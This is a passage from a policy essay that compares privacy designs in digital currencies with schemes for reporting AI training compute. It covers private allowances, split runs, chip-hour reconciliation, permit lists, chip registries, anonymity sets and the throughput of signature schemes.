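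The ban can't stop customers from computing on someone else's behalf, just as the original vouchers couldn't stop Alice's acquaintances from passing on her cash. It also raises the question of how many allowances to give resellers, which rent chips in bulk and sublet them to their own clients. A reseller with 500 clients will appear in a named report every month if it gets one allowance, but if it gets 500, someone has to check that the clients exist. Egan and Heim would have providers look into such subletting where relevant.

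### Runs that outgrow the allowance

A payment is instant, but a training run may last months, and its developer may not know at the start how large it will become. Suppose Alice's start-up trains a model on 90 chips for three months, within its allowance. The results are promising, so she continues training the same model on 20,000 chips. The provider now reports the work by name, but the authority never learns about the first three months, because computing already covered by vouchers stays private.

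The missing months contain about 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 0.3% of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, so the gap hardly affects the total for the largest models. It would matter more to a regulator interested in models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, because it would hide more than a quarter of such a run.

The allowance limits how fast a customer can compute privately, while the legal thresholds apply to the total compute that has gone into a model. A customer that used its full allowance on the same model every month would reach 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year without triggering a named report. That is twelve times the level at which the EU normally treats a model as general-purpose and requires documentation. Reaching the EU's notification threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would take more than eight years. A counter that never reset would fit the legal thresholds better, but it would eventually trigger a named report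 for every long-standing customer.

Customers could instead declare the size of a run in advance. If it exceeded the allowance, the provider would report the customer by name from the first hour. This would often be practical because chips are scarce and, as Egan and Heim note, customers who want thousands of them have to request them ahead of time, usually through a sales team. Egan and Heim also propose that providers reassess a customer whose purchases outgrow the stated project.

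Declarations reduce privacy because a plan reveals more than a bill. It shows the provider, and perhaps the authority, what a company intends to do, including projects it later abandons. A declaration also wouldn't have helped with Alice's model, because she originally planned a small one.

The authority could also ask for a customer's old bills once that customer appeared in a named report. The provider would probably still have them, so this would require no new data collection. But customers would no longer know whether use that is private today would stay private, so the allowance would offer privacy by promise rather than by construction, in the terms used earlier for currencies.

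A third option is to put a permanent pseudonym on each customer's monthly line. The authority could then see a run growing before it knew whose it was. But a year of linked figures can identify a company, for example if its computing triples just after it announces new funding. Of the three repairs, access to old bills seems the least intrusive, because it affects only customers who have already exceeded the allowance, while pseudonyms would expose every customer.

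### One developer with many companies

Companies are much easier to multiply than people, so the 334 customers in the example could all be subsidiaries of one developer. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $140 million, far more than setting up the companies.

The obvious fix is to give each corporate group a single allowance. Banks' rules for identifying a company's ultimate owners offer a starting point. The US definition that Egan and Heim cite covers anyone who owns at least 25% of a company or exercises substantial control over it.

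The percentage makes a big difference. With a 25% rule, five partners who each owned a fifth of every subsidiary would escape it unless the authority could show that one of them was in control. A 5% rule, the level at which private companies must list their owners under New York's law, would catch all five. But it would also group unrelated companies. If an investment fund held 5% of each of 40 start-ups, they would have to share one allowance, which would give each of them fewer than three chips.

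Counting by group would require the authority, or someone it trusts, to know who owns each customer. Egan and Heim's list of possible requirements includes the home addresses, birth dates and nationalities of owners and key staff. They intended the list for the few customers near the frontier, but the allowance scheme would extend it to a three-person company that rents ten chips. The owners would give up some of their own privacy to keep their company's computing private.

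The authority could question fewer customers by asking about ownership only when a customer used more than half the allowance. Customers with fewer than about 48 chips would not be asked. A developer could still avoid the questions by splitting a three-month run among subsidiaries that stayed below this level, but it would need 667 of them instead of 334. If the questions started at a tenth of the allowance, it would need 3,334, but any customer with more than about ten chips would have to disclose its owners.

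The unnamed reports could also help the authority detect split runs. If 334 lines stayed just below 10²³ FLOP for three months in a row, the authority would have reason to suspect a split run without knowing any names, and could ask the providers to look more closely at those customers. Some would be honest companies using their full allowance, like the restaurant that deposits $9,000 every evening.

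Egan and Heim suggest that a government team could investigate and spot-check companies, since only a few seek large amounts of computing. That works less well here, because a split run would be hidden among the small customers, and there are far more of them.

### Which jobs make up a run

The voucher prototype counted everything a user spent privately, so it needed no rule for deciding whether two payments belonged together. The compute scheme could likewise count every chip-hour, whatever the customer used it for. This would also make splitting harder. Egan and Heim estimate that development can take two to four times the compute of the final training. A 10²⁶ run could therefore use up 2,000 to 4,000 allowances, and a developer that wanted to keep all of its work private would need between 667 and 1,334 customers over three months.

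But counting everything would also identify customers who don't train models. A company that uses 150 chips to answer questions with a finished model would exceed the allowance every month. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing thresholds and finds that all of them depend on training compute and that none creates a duty for inference, the everyday use of a finished model. The authority would therefore receive the names of many customers whom no current threshold is meant to cover.

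Counting only training runs would avoid this, but then someone has to decide where a run begins and ends. Suppose Alice's start-up runs 20 training jobs in a month. Twelve are short tests of different designs, six continue the same model after hardware failures, and two add new skills to a model from last year. The six clearly belong to one run. The tests might count as part of that run or as research, and the last two jobs arguably belong to a run that started a year ago. Heim and colleagues expect that providers can tell training from inference, but that doesn't show them which training jobs contributed to the same model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* still lists both classifying and verifying computing workloads as unsolved problems.

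Distillation, which trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one, is even harder to classify. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with only 3% of its training compute. At the same ratio, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train could be distilled into one that took 3 × 10²⁴. If the rules ignored the original model's compute, training a very capable model could count as a fairly small run. If they included it, a student who trained a tiny model on the output of a leading one would appear to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that regulators in the EU, the US and the UK have no independent technical way to check whether developers have used distillation, fine-tuning or distributed training to get around a threshold.

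Customers could label each job with the model it belongs to, and the provider could add up the jobs with the same label. But the labels would show how many models a company was developing, how it divided its computing among them and which ones it had given up on. That information is valuable, especially to a provider that has invested in a competitor. The provider also couldn't check the labels without looking at the customer's code.

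It would probably be better to count all computing toward the allowance and ask about individual runs only after a customer had exceeded it. A company that only served a finished model could then say so, and the authority could leave it alone. The drawback is that the company would have to identify itself first.

### A fixed limit when training becomes more efficient

A euro buys a little less each year, whereas the same number of FLOP can train a more capable model, because better algorithms and training data reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5 but which scores higher on a range of benchmarks.

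A common estimate is that the compute needed for the same result falls by a factor of three each year. A result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would then take

10²⁶ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

two years later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts this in terms of hardware: if training a model required 10,000 H100 chips in 2022, it would have required only about 1,000 in 2024.

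The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) restates the study's result as a halving of the necessary compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of about 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

Later estimates vary much more:

- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds a factor of about 1.6 a year when the data and the size of the model stay the same.
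- Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrive at about 6. They placed 179 models on a single scale of ability and used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much of the improvement came from extra compute. The result depends heavily on the family, and the full range is 1 to 50.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looks at how cheaply later models match an ability that earlier ones already had. The 60 is an average over several levels of ability, which the author weighted subjectively.

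In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI reviewed published estimates, which ranged, with their error margins, from a factor of 1.1 to 300 a year. His own best guess was 10, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. He warned that the data are poor, because companies often don't publish their training compute and benchmarks quickly become too easy to show further progress.

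The allowance would become outdated at very different speeds across this range. The table shows what would happen after two years to a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. The third column is based on an allowance that stays at 10²³ FLOP, and the last shows how far the authority would have to reduce it to keep pace.

| Yearly gain | Compute for the same result | Customers needed over three months | Reduced monthly allowance |
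|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 84 | 24 chips |
| 3× | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 38 | 11 chips |
| 10× | 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 | 1 chip |
| 50× | 4 × 10²² FLOP | 1 | 1 chip for 28 hours |

At a factor of three, one customer could match today's 10²⁶ result within a single monthly allowance after a little over six years, or after three years at Ho's best guess.

These figures may overstate how much small customers gain from algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 may have come from two innovations that help more as developers use more compute. Ho reports that in the paper's experiments, replacing an older type of model with a modern one made training 6.3 times more efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern holds at larger scales, a customer with 97 chips benefits less from progress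 than the averages suggest. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so applying them to an allowance of 10²³ means extrapolating over five orders of magnitude.

Developers also differ in efficiency at any given time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same ability. The same allowance would therefore let a skilled company build a more capable model than an inexperienced one could, even if methods never improved.

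Whether a reporting threshold should fall over time depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability has to fall as training becomes more efficient. If the aim is to watch the leading developers, it has to rise, because the compute used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Starting from 10²⁶ FLOP, the first threshold would fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years if efficiency triples each year, while the second would rise to 2.5 × 10²⁷, more than 200 times higher. Egan and Heim want regular reviews, which could lower the threshold as efficiency improves or raise it if society becomes better at handling the risks.

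The private allowance makes sense only as protection against the first kind of danger, since nobody could train a leading model on 97 chips. The allowance would therefore have to shrink, and ordinary customers would lose privacy as it did. At the threefold rate, a university group that uses 30 chips would be well within the allowance today but would appear in named reports after two years, even if it still used the same 30 chips. After a little more than four years, the allowance would cover less than one chip. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that compute-based rules would probably stop working altogether if a single consumer graphics card became powerful enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

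The authority could keep the allowance fixed and test finished models for dangerous abilities instead. Efficiency gains would then matter less, because the authority would judge a model by its abilities rather than by the FLOP used to train it. But it would need access to the models of small customers as well as large ones, and the model is often what a customer most wants to keep secret. It would also have to find those models, which it couldn't do from reports without names.

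## Payer anonymity, issue records and device limits applied to computing

In the allowance scheme, as with the ECB's vouchers, anonymity depends on the amount, so compute customers are identified only when they use a lot of computing. In Project Tourbillon, anonymity depends on role. The payer is anonymous whatever the price, while the payee's bank knows who the payee is. Applied directly to computing, this rule would hide even the largest customers, whom compute reporting is meant to identify.

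### The buyer is the one to identify

Payer anonymity identifies the payee but not the payer. This makes sense when the authorities are interested in the money, since a shop may owe tax on it and an extortionist has to collect it. When a company rents chips to train a model, the payee is the compute provider, usually a large firm that openly sells computing. The regulator is concerned about the trained model, which the customer keeps. Under payer anonymity, the authority might learn that a provider had earned $140 million from one training run, but not who had paid for it.

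The roles fit better if the receiver is whoever gets the computing instead of whoever gets the money. The customer then has to give its name, while the provider could stay anonymous. The EU's notification already comes close to this, since the developer identifies itself but the guidelines don't list the provider among the things to report. A leaked notification therefore wouldn't show where the developer trains its models, but the authority also wouldn't know which provider to ask if it doubted the developer's figures.

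An authority that could identify only the provider could still tax its income, inspect its data centres and count its chips. Heim and colleagues suggest that governments collect aggregated, anonymised statistics on computing, which could reveal unequal access or growing market power. They also describe an EU directive under which data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment report their energy use and data traffic. Those figures cover each data centre as a whole and do not describe its customers.

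Statistics are little help after an accident, when investigators want to know who trained the model. Heim and colleagues want providers to keep records for this purpose and release the details only for an investigation or court case. Tourbillon's kind of anonymity would prevent this, because it hides the payer from the shop as well as from the authority. A weaker version could hide the customer only from the authority. The provider would then have the records, and the customer's privacy would depend on the rules for opening them.

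### Checking the total against the installed chips

Tourbillon's central bank signs every coin, so it can monitor how much currency is in circulation without knowing who holds it. Nobody issues computing, but the number of chips limits how much of it a provider can sell.

Suppose a provider has 50,000 chips. In a 30-day month, they offer

50,000 × 30 × 24 = 36 million chip-hours.

The provider accounts for them as follows:

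| Use | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Customers reported by name | 19.0 |
| Customers reported without a name | 8.5 |
| The provider's own projects | 2.0 |
| Idle chips | 3.0 |
| Repairs and maintenance | 1.0 |
| Total reported | 33.5 |
| Total available | 36.0 |
| Unexplained | 2.5 |

The missing 2.5 million chip-hours equal about 3,500 chips running all month. At the rate used for the allowance, they could perform 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same gap three months in a row could conceal 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the EU's notification threshold. The authority can detect the gap without knowing any small customer's name, and can ask the provider to explain it.

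The authority might not need to see the individual lines. If each customer's line were a Pedersen commitment, like the ones that hid Alice's payments, the authority could multiply the commitments and check only the total.

The check has to use chip-hours rather than FLOP. If chips average 40% of their top speed, an honest provider's customers will perform 60% fewer operations than the hardware's theoretical maximum, and a large hidden run could go undetected within that gap.

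A dishonest provider could still report a secret customer's hours as idle time. Power use offers a rough check, because servers draw considerably more power when they are working and the electricity company has its own meter. Heim and colleagues note that power doesn't rise in proportion to performance and that estimates may need calibrating for each type of hardware.

Resellers cause a different error, double counting. If a provider reports the 2.5 million chip-hours it sold to a reseller, and the same total includes the hours the reseller's clients used, those hours count twice. The double count could exactly cancel out a real gap, so the authority has to know which customers are resellers.

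The total also can't reveal that a developer has split up a run. If the developer divides it among 334 subsidiaries, the provider still reports every hour, so the reported hours still add up to the total. Reconciliation can detect missing hours, but it can't confirm that the hours belong to the customers who claim them.

Its precision depends on the provider's size. If 2% of chip-hours go unexplained even at honest providers, because of broken chips and faulty records, a provider with 50,000 chips would have 720,000 unexplained chip-hours a month. Hiding a run of 10²⁶ FLOP among them would take about eight years. With a million chips, it would take less than five months, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about two weeks. The authority would therefore have to demand the greatest precision from the largest providers, perhaps by checking each data centre separately.

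### A list of unused permits

Reconciliation finds missing hours only after someone has used them. eCash 2.0, the second Tourbillon prototype, keeps a list of unspent coins, and a check modeled on that list could take place before training starts.

Suppose a developer that reports a planned run receives single-use permits, each good for 10²⁴ FLOP, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses 100 permits. The authority signs each permit and puts a hash of its serial number on a list. Before a provider supplies the chips, it sends the permits to the authority, which checks that they are on the list and deletes their entries.

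Suppose that by June the authority has issued 500 permits and providers have redeemed 300. A thief then steals the signing key and forges 100 more. A check against a list of used permits would accept all 100, and total redemptions would be 400, below the 500 permits issued. The thief could therefore train a model above California's threshold without raising an alarm. eCash 1.0's list would miss counterfeit coins in the same way. With a list of unused permits, the first forgery would fail because it had no entry.

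The BIS points out that this kind of list also makes it easy to add fail-stop signatures, which let a key's owner prove that someone else has forged a signature. For permits, this would help settle a dispute in which a developer insists that a rejected permit is genuine.

The list also shows how much training developers have announced but not yet started. In June, 200 permits are outstanding, which represent 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The authority could publish that total without naming the permit holders.

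None of this requires anonymity, since an ordinary list of the developers' names would expose forgeries equally well and be much easier to run. Blind signatures and a mix network would stop the authority from learning which provider a developer used and when. But a mix network hides users only among the others in their batch, and perhaps three developers would collect permits in the same week. If only one of them had collected 100, redeeming 100 permits at one provider would identify that developer.

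Neither the EU's AI Act nor the California and New York laws require permission for a training run, but a permit system needn't go far beyond reporting. The permit could be a receipt that the authority sends automatically to every developer that reports a run. Heim and colleagues already suggest that providers ask for proof of notification before they supply the chips. A receipt on a list would be hard to forge, and a developer couldn't use it at two providers for two different runs.

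The list can't stop a provider that supplies chips without asking for a receipt. To catch that, the authority would have to compare the computing in the provider's named reports with the receipts the provider has redeemed. If the provider left the customer out of its reports, that customer's hours would be missing from the monthly total.

### Developers with their own chips

With the offline digital euro, a bank doesn't see the payment but knows how much money its customer loaded onto the phone, and the phone can hold only a limited amount. Similarly, when a developer uses its own data centre, no outside provider can report the computing. The closest counterpart to a loading record would be a record of who holds AI chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists an international registry of AI chips as one option, although its authors differ on which of their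 options, if any, would be desirable.

Unlike a banknote, a chip isn't used up when its owner uses it. Alice can spend the €60 she loads only once, but a developer who buys 1,000 chips can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the first year and the same again in the second. A limit on chips therefore works more like a speed limit than a spending limit. To keep a developer below 10²⁵ FLOP a year, the limit would have to be fewer than 800 chips.

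Estimates of how many chips a large run needs also differ. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10²⁶ operations would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips 90 days at 34% of their top speed. If each chip's top speed is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the round figure used here, about 38,000 chips would be enough. Heim and colleagues seem to have assumed a slower chip or left a margin. A regulator that based a limit on 60,000 chips could miss a run of this size that used only 38,000.

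Few governments would want to cap how many chips a company may own, but they could require holders above a certain number to register. The revoked US executive order similarly required reports on computing clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to 100,000 of the chips in this example. A cluster a third of that size could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, so a rule based on chip holdings alone would need a lower threshold.

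Companies can buy used chips from each other, just as Bob can receive offline digital euros from Alice without loading any himself, so a registry that recorded only the manufacturer's sales would soon be out of date. Large numbers of chips are harder to hide than money, because 30,000 of them need a big building, cooling and a power supply that the local grid operator will notice, but a hundred could run almost anywhere. The registry would therefore probably be most accurate for the largest holders, which matter most.

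*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists another option that resembles the limit on an offline payment. Manufacturers could physically restrict the connections between chips, so that an owner could hold many chips but not combine them efficiently for one very large run. Like the offline digital euro, this would rely on hardware that its owner can't alter. The designers of PayOff considered it naive to trust a phone's secure chip to that extent. A data centre's owner has far more money and expertise than a typical phone user, and can work on the hardware unobserved for months.

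The digital euro's greater privacy for offline payments makes sense because the amounts are small and the parties have to meet. Computing on one's own hardware has no such limits. Heim and colleagues observed in 2024 that the most advanced AI research took place at the biggest data centre operators or in partnership with them. Regulators shouldn't copy the digital euro by giving runs on a company's own chips more privacy than runs on rented ones. The largest developers would benefit most, and others would have a reason to buy chips instead of renting them.

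A registry might reveal less about the biggest companies than it seems to, because public estimates of their computing already exist. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much computing five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. Epoch AI had already published estimates of how many AI chips exist and who owns them. But a registry with exact numbers and addresses would be more useful to a spy or saboteur than an outsider's estimate. The authority could reduce this risk by storing the addresses separately from the totals.

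Once the authority knows how many chips a developer owns, it can compare the hours available on those chips with the hours the developer reports, as it would for a provider. The check is weaker for a developer because every entry comes from the same company and there are no customer bills to compare the entries with. Electricity meter readings would be one of the few independent sources.

### How few runs there are to hide among

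Leaving a developer's name out of a report protects the developer only if other developers could have filed the same report. Research on card payments shows that a record can quickly become unique, even among a million people.

In *Unique in the shopping mall* (2015), de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues examined three months of card payments by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops. The data, from one developed country, showed the shop, day and price of each payment but no names or account numbers. The researchers picked a few random payments by one person and checked whether anyone else had visited the same shops on the same days. Four payments were enough to single out 90% of the people. Also knowing the approximate prices increased the risk of identification by 22% on average.

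The researchers then made the data vaguer by grouping the shops into clusters of 350, replacing the exact day with a 15-day period, and giving only a broad price range. An observer who knew four of a person's payments could now single out fewer than 15% of people, but one who knew ten could single out more than 80%.

The study measured how many people were unique in the data, not how many a snoop could name. To name the person behind a record, a snoop must already know where that person shopped on several days. A spouse or employer can often learn this easily, and anyone can learn it from photos people post online.

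The payments were also pseudonymous. *Unique in the Shopping Mall*, MIT Media Lab's summary of the study, explains that all purchases with one card carried the same random number. Anyone who recognised four of them could use the number to find all the others. The study therefore supports leaving pseudonyms off the monthly lines in the allowance scheme, and is a reason to avoid the permanent pseudonyms that would let the authority watch a run grow.

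For very large runs, even a single line could be enough. Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, apparently as of mid-2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, including 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ FLOP, with 90% confidence. It describes its central estimates as probably too low because they rely on a database that includes only notable models. Growth from 33 to the forecast range would mean an average of two to seven new models a month.

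There are even fewer developers, because one company often trains several of these models. If two companies carried out six of a month's seven large runs, an unnamed report has an anonymity set of at most three companies.

A few details can be enough to identify an unnamed developer. Suppose an authority announces that a developer, which it does not name, started a run of about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March at a data centre in Ohio. Five developers started seven large runs that month. Only two of the runs were about that size, and only one of them was in Ohio. Anyone who follows the industry could name the developer, perhaps with the help of news reports about the data centre.

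A developer's own announcements and the European Commission's public list of models with systemic risk make it easier to link unnamed reports to the developer. Once a model is on that list, a competitor could match its release date with earlier unnamed reports and work out how long the training took. Withholding the developer's name would then protect the developer only for the months before the release.

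Anonymity protects small customers much better than large ones. If 5,000 companies used between 10 and 20 chips in April, an unnamed entry of 10,000 chip-hours could belong to any of them. But the authority doesn't need these customers' names, and anonymity works poorly for the customers it does want to know about, as with very large payments in Tourbillon.

A small anonymity set can also harm innocent developers. If an anonymously reported run breaks a rule and only two developers could have carried it out, both come under suspicion, and the innocent one may have to reveal its own projects to clear itself. If the report names the developer to the authority, no other developer has to answer questions.

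Epoch AI warns that rules based on training compute will either cover a large number of models or need higher thresholds over time. Keeping the threshold fixed would make unnamed developers harder to identify by placing them in a larger group, while raising it would keep the group small.

### Slow signatures and infrequent reports

Quantum-safe signatures slowed eCash 1.0 to 11 payments per second. That is too slow for a national currency, but it still adds up to

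11 × 86,400 ≈ 950,000 a day.

Suppose 100,000 compute customers each appear in one report a month, and processing a report takes as much work as processing a payment. At the payment system's speed, the authority could process all the reports in about two and a half hours. Each quantum-safe payment took more than five seconds instead of about one, but that delay wouldn't matter for reports because nobody has to wait for them at a checkout. The authority could also spread the deadlines over the month to avoid a rush.

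Reports that measure computing in more detail would change this. Heim and colleagues found that providers bill some customers by the second and others by the hour. If providers sent records to the authority at a similar level of detail, the numbers would grow quickly. The last three rows of this table assume a single provider with a million chips, eight to a server:

| Reporting rule | Records per second | Possible at 11 per second? | Possible at 2,452 per second, with ordinary signatures? |
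|---|---|---|---|
| One line a month for each of 100,000 customers | 0.04 | Yes | Yes |
| One record an hour for each server | 35 | No | Yes |
| One record an hour for each chip | 278 | No | Yes |
| One record a minute for each chip | 16,667 | No | No |

Detailed records show how quickly a customer used computing, which a monthly total does not. A total of 720,000 chip-hours could come from 1,000 chips that ran all month or from 30,000 chips that ran for one day. The second pattern looks more like part of a large run that a developer is dividing among several providers. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to estimate the rate of computing as well as the total. But the authority doesn't need hourly records to detect this pattern, because the provider could report the largest number of chips the customer used at once alongside the monthly total.

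The vouchers in the allowance scheme could also overload a slow system. Each customer gets 10,000 a month, so 100,000 customers need a billion. Signing them individually at 11 per second would take nearly three years. If voucher values doubled from one denomination to the next, as Tourbillon's coins do, 18 vouchers of different values would cover any amount up to 10,000, and the authority could sign a month's supply for everyone in about two days.

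A voucher system would need to make change and handle several coins at once, which the quantum-safe prototypes could not do. The speeds date from 2023, and later versions may well be faster. The speeds also give little indication of how the system would handle corrections, disputed bills or a provider that reports late.

An authority might not need quantum-safe signatures for some time, because a permit forged with a quantum computer is worthless once permits of that date have expired. If the authority kept a list of unused permits, it would reject the forgery even earlier. Someone could still decrypt recorded mix-network messages in ten years. That could be painful for a person who once paid a psychiatrist, but it would probably do a company little harm, since few competitors would by then care where it had trained an obsolete model.
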